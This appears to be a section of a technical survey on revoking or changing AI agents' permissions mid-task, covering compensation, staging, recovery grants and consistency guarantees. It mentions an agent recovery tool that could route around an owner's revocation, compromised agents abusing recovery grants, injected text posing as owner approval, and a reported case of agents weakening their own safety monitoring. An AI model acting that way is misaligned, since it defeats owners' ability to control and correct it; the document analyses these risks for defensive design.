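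Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system keeps retrying the missing steps. This needs no compensations but assumes that every step eventually succeeds. Revoking a permission breaks that assumption, because the service will refuse step 7 however often the agent tries.

A compensation can also fail, for example because of a bug, and then the system can neither complete the saga nor abort it. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing an alternative compensation in advance or having a person repair the fault. Some actions have no compensation, such as their example of firing a missile. The best available compensation for sending a letter may be to send a second one explaining the problem.

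According to Zhou and Zhang, agents make a half-done task harder to undo. A conventional program repeats a failed request with the same identifier, so the service can detect the duplicate. An agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the request or switching tools, and the service then can't identify the new attempt as the same purchase.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Sagas depend on a programmer who knows the steps in advance. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, avoid this by working from a log of what the agent actually did:

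1. RAC records every tool call, with its inputs and its result.
2. If a call fails and the fault looks temporary, RAC tries again.
3. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If that fails too, RAC goes backward through the log and runs the undo action for each completed call, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight".
5. It adds a summary of what happened to the text that the agent's model reads next.

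The undo actions come from the developer's settings or the tool's description. If neither lists one, RAC uses a language model to find one.

On τ²-bench's customer-service tasks, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, depending on the industry, compared with 45% to 90% for the same kind of agent without it. Giving up cleanly counted as success. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole job in advance, did about as well as RAC. The differences were larger on three problems with failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. The table shows successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

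| Failure | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails, so the agent must cancel the other two | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Three runs per problem are very few. With the stronger model, GPT-5.4, every method failed the flight problem in all three runs. Perera and colleagues attribute these failures to hallucinations.

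RAC is meant for faults, but a revocation is the owner's decision. If the firewall service refused step 7 because of a revocation, RAC's procedure would have a model look for another tool to do the same thing, such as a shell script that calls the cloud provider directly. This would help the agent get around the owner's decision. A recovery program should detect refusals and never try to work around them.

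RAC also assumes that a tool with no known undo action has no lasting effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. For permission changes, it is safer for a program to treat an effect as irreversible until somebody supplies a way to undo it.

### Holding effects back

Nobody has to undo an effect that hasn't happened yet. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, put a layer of software between the agent and its tools that treats effects in three main ways:

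- **Reversible** effects, such as a database edit or a refundable booking, happen at once. If the group of steps fails, Atomix compensates for them in reverse order.
- **Bufferable** effects, such as writing a local file, wait in a staging area.
- **Irreversible** effects, such as an email or a bank transfer, wait at a gate. The agent receives a message that the action is in the queue and carries on.

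When the agent finishes a group of steps, the program running the agent seals the group so that nothing can be added. Atomix releases the waiting effects once no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive, or discards them if the group fails.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on an email that should not go out because the task had failed. Out of 500 attempts, Atomix sent none, while a method that relied on compensation sent 400. All 500 valid emails still went out. Two other methods that hold messages back also sent no invalid emails, so the benefit comes from waiting. The gate depends on correct labels. When the test gave emails the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500.

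In a separate test on retail tasks, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Agents with Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving unwanted changes behind. Restoring a saved checkpoint and replaying the steps worked for 16 tasks (53%), and the other methods worked for at most 7%.

This design suits permission changes because Atomix lets a developer add a check just before the release, and that check could use the current rules. If the owner had withdrawn permission to send mail, Atomix would discard the waiting emails, and nobody would need permission to send corrections.

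But some effects, such as opening the firewall and making the old database read-only, can't wait, so other people can see them before the group is complete. Atomix also can't make two irreversible effects at different companies happen together. If the first goes through and the second keeps failing, it can only report which one happened.

### When a revocation forbids its own clean-up

A compensation needs permission like any other action, so revoking a permission can block it. The table shows each step of the database move after the owner has withdrawn the network permission and required approval for deletions.

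| Step | Can the effect wait until the end? | How to undo it | May the agent undo it after the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: open the firewall rule | No | Close the rule | No |
| 3: make the old database read-only | No | Make it writable again | Yes |
| 4 and 5: copy the records | No | Delete the copies | Only with a person's approval |
| 6: switch the application | Yes, until the copy is complete | Switch back and copy back anything written since | Yes |
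| 8: delete the old copy | Yes | Restore a backup, if there is one | Depends on the backup |

Like the loss of the network permission, the new rule on deletions is an obstacle, because the first compensation in the saga is a deletion. In RAC's published procedure, the rollback ends at the first compensation that fails. If the service refused the deletion, RAC would never reach the step that makes the old database writable, although the agent still has permission for that step.

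An agent's permission to undo its actions needs limits like any other permission, because a refund moves money and a cancellation can ruin somebody's trip. Zhang (2026) takes this view in *Agent libOS*, which describes a program that manages agents much as an operating system manages ordinary programs. The program records whether an effect can be rolled back, but this record does not grant permission to roll it back. Zhang states that any future feature for compensation would need its own authority and its own audit record.

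Agent libOS also keeps a permission revoked when an administrator starts a new copy of the agent from a checkpoint that predates the revocation. This is the right rule for security, but restoring the agent from before step 2 would neither close the firewall nor give the agent permission to close it.

### Recovery authority

The remedy is to reserve recovery authority before the agent makes changes it may have to clean up. This narrow grant stays in force when the agent's other permissions are tightened, and it covers only the steps needed to reach a safe state. Garcia-Molina and Salem similarly suggest that a saga's first transaction can store the code for all the compensations the saga may need later, but an agent also needs permission to run that code.

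For the firewall, it could work like this:

1. Before step 2, the program that runs the agent chooses a unique name for the new firewall rule.
2. The enforcement point issues a recovery grant that allows one action, closing the rule with that name. If it can't issue the grant, it refuses to open the rule.
3. When the owner withdraws the network permission, the system shows the owner which recovery grants remain.
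4. The program closes the rule, which uses up the grant.

After the permission change during the database move, the program would make the old database writable again and close the firewall. The application would work as it did before the move, and the copied customer records would stay on the new machine until a person approved their deletion. The company would lose some hours of copying but no data.

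Before Agent libOS sends a request to an outside service, it reserves the authority for that request and records the planned action. If it can establish that the request never started, it gives the authority back. If the outcome is unknown, it treats the authority as used and doesn't repeat the request. A natural extension would be to reserve, at the same time, the authority to undo the request, but Zhang has not built this.

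A permission that survives revocation is an obvious target for attackers, and the most serious danger is that it is too broad. An owner tired of stranded tasks might pre-approve "whatever is needed to clean up", which would let an attacker who controls the agent do almost anything in the name of recovery. Each grant should therefore cover only effects that the agent itself produced.

The details of the undo action need protection too. If the agent bought something, the undo action might be a refund, which an attacker would want to redirect to a different account. The grant should lock the refund's amount and destination account when the agent makes the payment. RAC sometimes uses a language model to work out the inputs for an undo action, which is risky if an attacker can influence what the model reads.

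Even a narrow grant can do harm at the wrong time. A compromised agent could close the firewall halfway through a copy, or after another team has started using the same firewall rule. The enforcement point should check whether anyone else now depends on the rule. If the owner distrusts the agent, a simple program with a fixed script should hold the grant instead. The owner should also be able to cancel the grant. Until someone uses or cancels it, it counts as a remaining way to exercise the old authority.

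### Replanning and the compliance test

The third option is to continue under the new rules with a different plan. Businesses faced this problem in the 1990s, when they began using software to pass orders, claims and applications from one step to the next. Ellis and colleagues described it in 1995 as "dynamic change", in which a procedure changes while cases are partway through it.

Suppose a company ships and bills each order in parallel, and a new procedure requires it to ship first. An order that has been billed but not shipped matches no stage of the new procedure. If the software puts the order at the beginning, the customer is billed twice, and if it puts the order after the billing step, the customer never gets the goods. Van der Aalst proposed in 2001 that the software identify the part of a procedure that a change makes unsafe, and move a case, such as an order, to the new procedure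 only after it has left that part.

Workflow researchers also developed a compliance test, which lets a running case move to the new rules only if its history could have occurred under them. The next table applies this test to four possible changes after step 4 of the database move.

| Change | Could steps 1 to 4 have happened under the new rules? | Can the agent still finish steps 5 to 7? |
|---|---|---|
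| Require approval for deletions | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw permission to switch the application | Yes | No |
| Withdraw permission to open firewall rules, but not to close them | No | Yes |
| Withdraw all permission over network settings | No | No |

The test gives the right answer for the first and last changes. In the second row, the case passes the test, but the agent gets stuck at step 6. The timing rule for software updates has the same gap. To close it in either one, the system must also check that the new rules let the agent finish.

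The third change fails the test even though it would do no harm, and the timing rule would let it take effect at once.

Workflow software usually leaves a case that fails the test under the old rules. This is sensible for a billing procedure but dangerous for permissions. In the earlier example, the agent has already spent $800 when its limit drops to $500, so its history can never comply, and leaving it under the old rules would let it spend even more. The new limit should apply from the agent's next purchase, and the system should treat the failed test as a reason to warn the owner that past effects may need repair.

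Replanning also requires an agent that can find another way to finish the task. When Santos-Grueiro's agents lost permission to publish to production, most of the stronger ones switched to staging, but their instructions had named that alternative. In the database move, the agent might ask the owner to open a temporary connection, or send the orders through a storage service that both machines can already reach.

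### Re-examining only the approvals that a change affects

The compliance test accepts or rejects a whole case, even if a change affects only a small part of it. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a graph of what each approval depends on. One kind of node holds what the user has authorized, another holds facts from trusted sources, and a third holds anything derived from these. An arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first.

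When something changes, the system finds the set Δ of nodes that the change alters directly. The nodes it has to re-examine are

> *I* = Δ together with every node that depends on Δ, directly or indirectly

All other approvals remain valid. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to book flights for passengers A and B at no more than $100 each, then changes B's date. The system invalidates B's chosen flight but keeps A's. If B's new flight costs $120, it asks the user only whether to raise B's limit. Before each action, the system checks again that nothing the approval depends on has changed.

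Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks. Plain agents made an unsafe change in 75 of 492 runs, compared with 8 for agents with the graph. Task success improved or stayed the same in five of the six combinations of model and industry. Two language models judged which changes were unsafe, and a person settled their disagreements.

In the airline tasks, the full system had 6 unsafe runs out of 150, compared with 21 for a version that discarded all approvals after each change but still asked only for what was missing. Discarding more approvals should if anything be safer, so some of the difference may be chance. A more controlled test limited the number of questions the system could ask. With four answers available, using the graph led to a safe and successful outcome in 91.7% of cases, compared with 37.5% when the system discarded every approval,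 because it then used up the answers on things that hadn't changed.

In the database move, the graph would let the agent keep copying orders after the owner changed the rule on deletions, whereas a strict check of the policy version would not. At step 7, the system would detect that it lacked authority to close the firewall and ask the owner for permission. This works well if the owner answers quickly, but the method repairs only approvals, so the firewall stays open until the answer comes. The method also relies on a developer to list the dependencies correctly.

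### Does reversibility limit how far an agent can adapt?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". They divide actions into those that change nothing, such as reading a file, those that have an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for, and those that can't be undone at all. If the user changes the request, a conflicting action that needs compensation carries a penalty that no planner can avoid, and a conflicting irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new request fully.

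This is correct, but mostly by definition, since the proof restates what the four classes mean. A further claim is that if half of an agent's tools are hard to reverse, for example, at least half of its actions will be too. That doesn't follow, because an agent with one tool for reading files and one for sending email may read a hundred files and send one email.

The practical proposal is for the agent to find the earliest hard-to-reverse action that conflicts with the new request, undo everything from that action onward, and replan. Zhai and colleagues tested this in 1,008 runs with simulated tools. In each run, a user changed the request partway through, and another model scored the result from 1 to 5.

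| Response to the change | Average score | Average number of completed steps discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on with the new request, undoing nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Undo from the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 |

Undoing from the earliest conflict worked almost as well as starting again and discarded far less work, though it used about 17% more tokens. Its advantage over carrying on was largest (2.72 against 1.92) when the user narrowed the request, the change most like tightening permissions. With the weaker model GPT-4o-mini, the overall advantage nearly disappeared.

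These were changes to what the user wanted, not to what the agent was allowed to do, and that difference matters in the database move. Opening a firewall rule has an exact inverse, so Zhai and colleagues would class it as reversible. Their procedure checks for conflicts only among actions that are hard to reverse, so it would find none and undo nothing. The agent would then have to make a new plan under rules that forbid closing the firewall.

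After the owner's change, this agent can no longer undo an action it could have undone before. Whether an action is reversible depends on permissions as well as tools, so a system should classify it as reversible only while somebody has both the means and the permission to undo it.

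## Checking a rule change before applying it

The database owner could have discovered in advance that the change would leave the firewall open, because the agent's plan and both versions of the rules already existed and could be compared without running the agent. An advance check can cover every task the rules allow, whereas the compliance test examines the history of one running task. The check must determine whether legitimate work can still finish and whether the new rules allow anything harmful.

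### How a wider permission can block work

*Agenra* deals with permissions that an agent can use only a limited number of times. Suppose the rules contain two permissions, in this order:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

Suppose an agent has two single-use permissions, the first to delete B and the second to delete A. Each deletion uses up the first unused permission that covers it, so the agent can delete A and then B. If an administrator widens the first permission to cover either A or B, deleting A uses up that permission. The remaining permission doesn't cover B, so a task that used to work fails. The agent can also delete A twice, which the old rules prevented.

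Comparing the two versions one call at a time would reveal neither problem, because both versions allow deleting A and both allow deleting B. A trial run might also miss both problems if it deletes B before A, since that order still works.

A smarter way of choosing which permission to use up would not always help, because the system has to choose before it knows what the agent will need later. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent begins with A. If the system uses up the first permission, the agent can no longer do B, and if it uses up the second, the agent can no longer do C.

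### Comparing whole workflows

Write Adm(*R*) for all the sequences of calls that a rule set *R* admits. A change breaks no workflow if

> Adm(old) ⊆ Adm(new)

There can be too many sequences to list, so Agenra compares ledgers, which record how much of each permission the agent has used. It looks for a relation between the old ledger and the new one that meets two conditions:

1. The relation holds at the start, when the agent has used nothing.
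2. Whenever the relation holds and the old rules allow a call, the new rules allow it too, and the relation still holds afterward.

By induction, every sequence of any length that worked before still works. For example, when an administrator raises a quota, the relation is that every permission has at least as many uses left under the new rules as under the old ones. Each call under the new rules uses either the same permission as it would under the old rules or an earlier one that had already run out under the old rules, and the relation still holds in both cases.

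A change passes automatically if it raises a quota, adds a permission to the end of the list, or swaps two permissions that never cover the same call. For other changes to limited permissions, a program proposes a relation and Lean checks it. Checking a change takes about a tenth of a second.

Agenra was tested on 51 revisions written by its designers. A separate exhaustive search found that 21 preserved every workflow and 30 did not, and Agenra certified exactly those 21. This is a strong result for the method, but it doesn't show how many changes in real businesses would pass.

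### "Nothing breaks" and "nothing new is allowed"

In another of Agenra's examples, an agent has to look up Alice's address and send her the public part of a report once. Raising the lookup quota from one to two lets the agent check the address again. Raising the send quota from one to two lets it send a second message if a reviewer approves it, although the task called for only one. Both changes get the same certificate because every workflow that worked before still works.

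The certificate therefore doesn't establish that a change is safe. Four revisions of the deletion rules show that the two properties are independent:

| Revision | Required workflows that still work | Allows a forbidden deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the two permissions | 6 of 6 | No |
| Add a second permission to delete A | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the permission to delete A | 1 of 6 | No |
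| Widen "delete B" to "delete A or B" | 4 of 6 | Yes |

To guarantee that nothing new is allowed, the reverse inclusion must hold, Adm(new) ⊆ Adm(old). Both inclusions hold only if the two versions admit the same sequences, so any change to what is admitted violates at least one of them. The owner therefore has to specify which workflows the change is meant to add or remove, so that the check can look for any others. Withdrawing the network permission during the database move would fail the first test, and the list of lost workflows would include the move itself. The owner could still make the change, but the result would be a useful warning.

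Agenra checks for harmful additions by searching for sequences that break a separately written safety requirement. It found the second message to Alice this way. The search took less than a second for workflows of up to six events but more than two and a half minutes for eight, so it suits only small workflows.

Agenra's certificates also assume that each task starts fresh under the new rules. For a task already running, the system would have to carry over the counts of what the agent has already used. If it reset them to zero, an agent that had sent its one allowed message could send another, even if both versions of the rules allowed only one.

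### Testing new rules on past decisions

Many rules have no quotas, and administrators often change these rules in response to mistakes. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that revises its own rules from feedback. A language model proposes the revisions, and an ordinary program tests them for two faults.

A conflict occurs when two rules give opposite decisions on the same event. For example, one rule might forbid sending confidential files outside the company while another allows the legal team to send files to anyone. Events have a fixed set of fields and values, so the program can check whether any possible event falls under both rules. If one does, the program rejects the revision and returns both rules to the model.

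A regression is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The program finds regressions by rerunning past cases. On a mix of three safety benchmarks, VEPA's updates reversed 3.8% of previously correct decisions, compared with 6.6% to 12.7% for four other methods.

These tests cover both wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions, but only in already labeled cases. They also judge each event by itself, so they could miss a second message to Alice that looked exactly like the first. VEPA tolerates some regressions if the revision fixes enough other mistakes. For permissions, one newly allowed dangerous action should be enough to reject the change.

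A rule that passes still has no effect until enough cases support it. If *s* past cases agree with the rule and none disagrees, VEPA's median estimate of its error rate is

> 1 − 0.5^(1/(*s* + 1))

The rule becomes active when this estimate falls to 5%, which takes 13 cases with no disagreement. It takes about 32 cases with one disagreement and about 51 with two. Nguyen and colleagues note that a business can set a stricter standard for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them. Under the same model, being 95% sure that the error rate is below 5% would take 58 cases with no disagreement.

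This suits new permissions better than urgent prohibitions, because an owner who discovers a leak can't wait for 13 examples. VEPA also deactivates a rule when later feedback contradicts it. Deactivating a prohibition may widen the agent's permissions without anyone having requested it.

### Frozen snapshots and staged release

Past cases can't show everything that will happen in use, so some companies introduce changes gradually. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe how Uber does this for the rules on what its customer-facing agents may discuss and do:

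1. The active rules are a frozen snapshot. To change them, someone edits a copy, which leaves the snapshot as it was.
2. The copy has to pass tests on clear-cut cases, on attacks and difficult cases, and on samples of real traffic. The examples that prompted the change are kept out of these tests.
3. A person who did not propose the change reviews it.
4. The new version runs in shadow mode, in which it makes decisions on live traffic but doesn't enforce them.
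5. It then applies to a limited share of the traffic before it becomes active everywhere. If problems appear, the previous snapshot stays in force or returns.

The tests have to measure wrongly blocked requests as well as wrongly approved ones, because a change that improves safety can also block more legitimate requests. In one of Pal and colleagues' experiments, adding a list of prohibited requests to a list of permitted ones cut wrong approvals from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised wrong refusals from 3.6% to 8.2%.

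Persona Guardrail checks users' requests and agents' final answers but not the tool calls in between. Frozen snapshots would work for tool permissions too, but shadow mode can't show what an agent would do after an action that the active rules block. Restoring an old snapshot also brings back the old rules without undoing anything the agent did under the new ones.

### Why tightening is more urgent than widening

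Tightening an agent's permissions late can allow harm, while widening them late usually only causes delay. If a ban on deletions arrives ten minutes late, the agent may have already deleted the old copy of the database, whereas a ten-minute delay in permission to delete it only leaves the copy taking up space for that long. The main exception is a permission the agent needs for repairs, such as closing a hole in the firewall, because the hole stays open until the permission arrives.

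Staged release suits changes that widen permissions, because they can start with a few agents while somebody watches for trouble. An urgent change that restricts permissions should apply to all agents at once, because any agent not yet covered keeps the dangerous permission.

When a change tightens some permissions and loosens others, the tightening should normally come first. But this order isn't always enough. In the earlier example of the exported customer records, the agent also must not get permission to send outside mail until every unit of work that used the export permission has ended.

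### Requests that come back to life

Widening an agent's permissions can also let old requests through. Suppose the deletion of the old copy is waiting for a person's approval, and the owner drops the approval requirement to speed up unrelated cleaning. If the system rechecks waiting requests against the current rules, the deletion now passes, and the database loses its backup without anyone having reviewed the deletion. Rechecking helps when permissions are tightened, because it stops waiting requests that the new rules forbid, but here it causes the problem. An agent that keeps retrying a refused action can also succeed once the rules are loosened.

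When an agent's permissions are widened, the safest policy is to apply the change only to later requests and to cancel or resubmit those already waiting. To catch retries, the system has to keep a record of the actions it denied. The monitor in *ClawSentry* (2026) keeps this record for the rest of the session. It uses fixed rules to detect exact repeats and a language model to detect the same action attempted in another way, which it sends for closer review.

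A permission can also remain in force after the task that justified it ends. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tested whether a malicious task could reuse permissions granted for earlier, harmless ones. When each permission covered only the exact resource, 1.2% to 3.9% of attacks still succeeded. None succeeded when each permission was tied to its task, but users had to approve the same legitimate actions again for every new task.

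### Should authority only shrink during a session?

One way to avoid the dangers of widening an agent's permissions mid-task is to forbid it. The system in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) comes close to this. It turns the user's request into a short-lived certificate that can narrow the permissions the business has given the agent but never add to them. If the user asks for a summary of some records, the agent can no longer export them, even if a document it reads contains an instruction to do so.

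Agents discover legitimate needs for new permissions as they work. An agent diagnosing a slow server may need to restart a program nobody had mentioned. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that the authority a task needs can change even if the agent doesn't, as when a programming task moves from testing code to publishing it. A narrow, fixed set of permissions would block that work, while a set broad enough for every possibility would give the agent too much power from the start.

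Zhu and Wang handle planned changes by issuing more than one certificate. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate covers only searching. After the user chooses, the system issues a second certificate that covers deleting a single record.

Zhang and Zhang instead fix a ceiling *B*, the most the agent may ever do under the grant. If the program proposes the permissions *P*, the agent gets

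> *P* ∩ *B*

meaning only those that are also within the ceiling. Permissions below the ceiling can shrink at any time, but they can grow only if specified evidence supports it. Only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. The grant also lists which changes to the agent it survives, so adding an unlisted tool suspends it.

The evidence must not come only from the agent. If an agent gains authority by passing tests it can write itself, a compromised agent can obtain any authority up to the ceiling *B*. The real security limit is therefore *B*, however little authority the agent starts with. A lower limit requires evidence the agent can't produce, such as a fresh signature from a person.

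This compromise seems better than a strict ban on growth because it leaves room for unforeseen needs. But it is only a formal model, without experiments, and it depends on someone choosing a sensible ceiling.

### Who may change the rules

The agent should be able to request wider permissions but not grant them. *Progent* (2025) enforces this with a solver, a program that determines whether the new rules allow any call the old ones did not. Narrower rules can take effect at once, while wider ones need approval. But an administrator can remove this protection by setting the system to approve all wider rules automatically.

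Text the agent reads shouldn't count as approval either, even if it looks like an instruction from the owner. In ClawSentry, new permissions take effect only through channels reserved for the operator. Such a boundary addresses a real risk. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

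The person or program that proposes wider permissions should not also approve them. At Uber, a program can suggest new rules, but it can't approve them, alter the test labels or change the active version. Agenra requires every effect to satisfy both the user's permissions and the application's. Either side can therefore tighten the rules alone, but both must loosen their permissions to allow an effect that both forbid.

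An agent can cause harm by giving up its own permissions, which Zhang and Zhang allow it to do freely. If an agent gave up its network permission after step 2 of the database move, it would leave the firewall open, just as the owner did. The system should refuse such a request until the agent has closed the firewall or somebody else has taken over the job.

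## Consistency guarantees for permission changes

An owner who changes an agent's permissions partway through a task needs to know which guarantees will still hold while the change takes effect, but few systems allow such changes at all. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems for agents, found only six systems that clearly let users change or revoke a permission after first setting it, and two of those allow this only between sessions.

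The seven guarantees in the table are a synthesis, each based on a published mechanism. Published proposals cover only some of the guarantees, and nobody has tested all seven together.

| Guarantee | Statement | Main assumptions | Closest published mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Current rules | When an effect commits, the version in force at its enforcement point allows it | No effect bypasses its enforcement point; the check and the write are one indivisible step | Commit-time authorization (Santos-Grueiro) |
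| 2. Limited leftovers | After the owner orders a tightening, at most *k* effects that the new version forbids still happen, and the owner knows *k* in advance | The limit covers every copy of the permission, including those that helper agents hold | Operation budgets (Parakhin) |
| 3. One version per unit | Each unit of work has the effects it would have had wholly under the old version or wholly under the new one | Somebody has marked where units begin and end; the record of what each has used is complete | The rule on prior and future use (Neamtiu and colleagues) |
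| 4. A way to safety | While a unit is open, somebody has permission to take the steps that bring it to a safe state | Somebody has defined the safe states; the steps work when tried | Sagas (Garcia-Molina and Salem), which supply the steps but not the permission |
| 5. One justification | Every effect rests on a single justification that is complete and current when the effect commits | Issuers are honest; the policy lists every relevant fact | Commit-time authorization |
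| 6. Confirmed completion | The system reports a change complete only after every enforcement point has confirmed it | The list of enforcement points is complete; the confirmations are true | Authorization quiescence (Zhu and Wang) |
| 7. No revival | A widening never lets through a request made before it | The system knows when each request was made and recognizes repeats | The rule that a retired grant never becomes active again (Zhu and Wang) |

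An enforcement point that has not yet received a change still satisfies the guarantee of current rules when it applies the old rules, so the owner also needs a limit, *k*, on leftovers. If *k* is zero, enforcement is immediate, meaning that nothing the new version forbids can take effect once the owner orders the change.

"No revival" concerns requests that needed the wider rules, since a request that was allowed all along can go ahead. A single test covers both this guarantee and current rules:

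> An effect may commit only if every version in force from its request to its commit point allows it.

The permission versions between a request and its execution matter too. Suppose the agent requests a deletion at 11:30, the owner bans deletions at noon, and the owner lifts the ban at one o'clock. If the deletion is still pending after the ban is lifted, the rules would allow it both when it was requested and when it would run, but it must not go ahead, because the ban should have canceled it.

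### Comparable proposals

Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, come closest to a comparable set. In their model, a grant lists the effects an agent may have during a task, instead of the tools it may call. They prove five results, two of which correspond to guarantees in the table. One is that no effect falls outside the grant, provided that every call passes an enforcement point and each tool's declared effects are accurate. The other limits the number or total size of effects. Before each effect, the system reserves part of the task's budget *B*, and it refuses any reservation that would break the condition

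> reserved + committed ≤ *B*

When an effect commits, its amount moves from "reserved" to "committed". The sum of the two stays the same, so the committed total never exceeds *B*, regardless of the number of helpers or retries. After a revocation, the system grants no new reservations, so the effects that still commit can't total more than what was already reserved. Requests with unknown outcomes count as committed until somebody resolves them.

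Wei and Xiong also show that delegation can only narrow authority, that text the agent reads can't widen it, and that a restriction survives a transfer between services if each translation preserves its meaning. None of their five results guarantees that a unit of work runs under only one version of the permissions, or that there is a way to reach a safe state. Wei and Xiong have not yet measured a deployed system.

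Database researchers have designed ways to apply the current policy while using only one version of it in each transaction. Iskander and colleagues call it "precision" when servers agree on a version and "accuracy" when they use the latest one. None of their approaches scores high on precision, accuracy and performance together. *Sintr* (2026) describes a database whose users don't trust one another, so other users must vouch for each write. The database stores policies as versioned data. An ordinary transaction counts as having read the policy on everything it writes, and it aborts if that policy changes before it commits. A policy change also aborts if a transaction that comes later in the order has already committed under the old policy. This keeps the order of transactions consistent, but an owner who urgently needs to revoke a permission may have to try again while the agent keeps working.

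*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) defines four levels of safety for the effects of tool calls. One level, compensation safety, requires that an abandoned workflow leave no effects, assuming its compensations are correct and succeed. The paper's model leaves out policy violations, so it doesn't cover a compensation that the rules forbid.

For confirmed completion, the best evidence comes from Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They divide a revocation into six stages:

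1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. A receiver acknowledges the message.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway, meaning an enforcement point in front of some tools, applies it.
6. No forbidden effect occurs during a set observation period.

Evidence from the first four stages can't establish that the revocation worked. Two runs can look identical through stage 4, even if every gateway then applies the revocation in one run and a gateway in the other never receives it and lets a call through. Liu and colleagues reproduced this on 16 cloud machines with eight gateways. One of the two receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but a deliberate network fault kept it from reaching that receiver's four gateways. In every trial, those gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. That share follows from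 the test's layout, so it doesn't show how often such faults occur. When an agent chose its own calls, a normal revocation blocked all 31 calls the agent made afterward. With the fault, 344 calls went through and had 145 effects.

Some proposals do not require every node to confirm a permission change. In *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points* (2026), a new policy becomes active once a strict majority of the nodes, such as five of eight, report that they have applied it. This can be safe if a majority must also agree on each action, but an agent's enforcement points usually decide alone, so a single outdated one can let a forbidden effect through. The gateway in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) rejects actions proposed under an earlier state of the agent's authority. Its stronger guarantees, which apply at the moment an action takes effect,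 depend on additional mechanisms that the paper did not evaluate.

| Proposal | Guarantees it comes near | Main gap for permission changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and Xiong | Current rules, limited leftovers | A unit can run under two versions or get stranded |
| Iskander and colleagues | Current rules, one version per unit | Relies on rolling work back |
| *Sintr* | Current rules, one version per unit | Relies on aborting, and the policy change itself may abort |
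| Trofimov and Novikov | A way to safety | Leaves permissions out |
| Liu and colleagues | Confirmed completion | Covers only the listed gateways and calls, for a limited time |

### Why the guarantees conflict

Suppose a unit of work consists of two effects, *a* and *b*. It is safe for both to happen or for neither to happen, but not for *a* to happen alone. The old version allows both. The agent has already committed *a*, which nobody can reverse, when the owner changes the rules at time *t*. The new version forbids *b*, whoever carries it out. The owner might want three things:

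- **Immediate enforcement:** nothing that the new version forbids commits after *t*.
- **One version:** the unit has the effects it would have had wholly under the old version or wholly under the new one.
- **Completion:** *b* eventually commits.

These can't all hold:

1. The agent has not committed *b* by time *t*, so *b* can only commit later.
2. The new version forbids *b*, so under immediate enforcement it never commits, and completion fails.
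3. Nobody can reverse *a*, so the unit is permanently left with *a* alone, which is unsafe.
4. The old version would have produced both effects, so this is not the result of running under the old version. If the new version forbids *a* as well, it would have produced neither effect. The unit then matches neither version, so the one-version requirement fails too.

The proof also shows that immediate enforcement and completion are incompatible even without the one-version requirement. No enforcement mechanism, however fast, can provide both. If the owner chooses completion, the unit finishes as it would have under the old rules, so the owner also gets one version. If the owner chooses immediate enforcement, the unit is stranded, and the owner keeps one version only if the new rules would have allowed *a*.

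In the database move, *a* is opening the firewall rule and *b* is closing it. Anyone with access can technically reverse the opening, but only by closing the rule, which the new version forbids. The proof therefore applies if the ban covers everyone, but if it covers only the agent, the owner can still close the rule by hand.

Trofimov and Novikov describe a related limit, which also applies to Atomix: no program above the tools can make irreversible effects from several tools happen together. The tools themselves must take part in a commit protocol, in which each first guarantees that it can carry out its effect. For permission changes, this only moves the conflict earlier. If the owner forbids *b* after a service has guaranteed it, the service must either carry out *b* anyway or break its guarantee and leave the unit incomplete.

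### Four ways out

Each way out of the conflict removes one of the proof's premises, and each has a price.

| Way out | Premise it removes | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: apply the change only after *b* | The new version applies before *b* | Immediate enforcement, for as long as the unit runs |
| Staging: hold *a* back until *b* is ready | *a* has already happened | Time, and any use of *a* in the meantime |
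| Undoing: take only steps that somebody can and may reverse | Nobody can reverse *a* | The work already done, and tasks that have no reversible route |
| Recovery authority: let the new version allow *b* and nothing else of its kind | The new version forbids *b* | A complete ban |

Staging usually needs help from the service, such as a hold on a plane seat that lapses if nobody pays. It isn't possible for an action that can't wait, such as opening the firewall, or when the agent has to act to learn something. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent negotiating for a user, which has to send an offer to find out how the other side will react.

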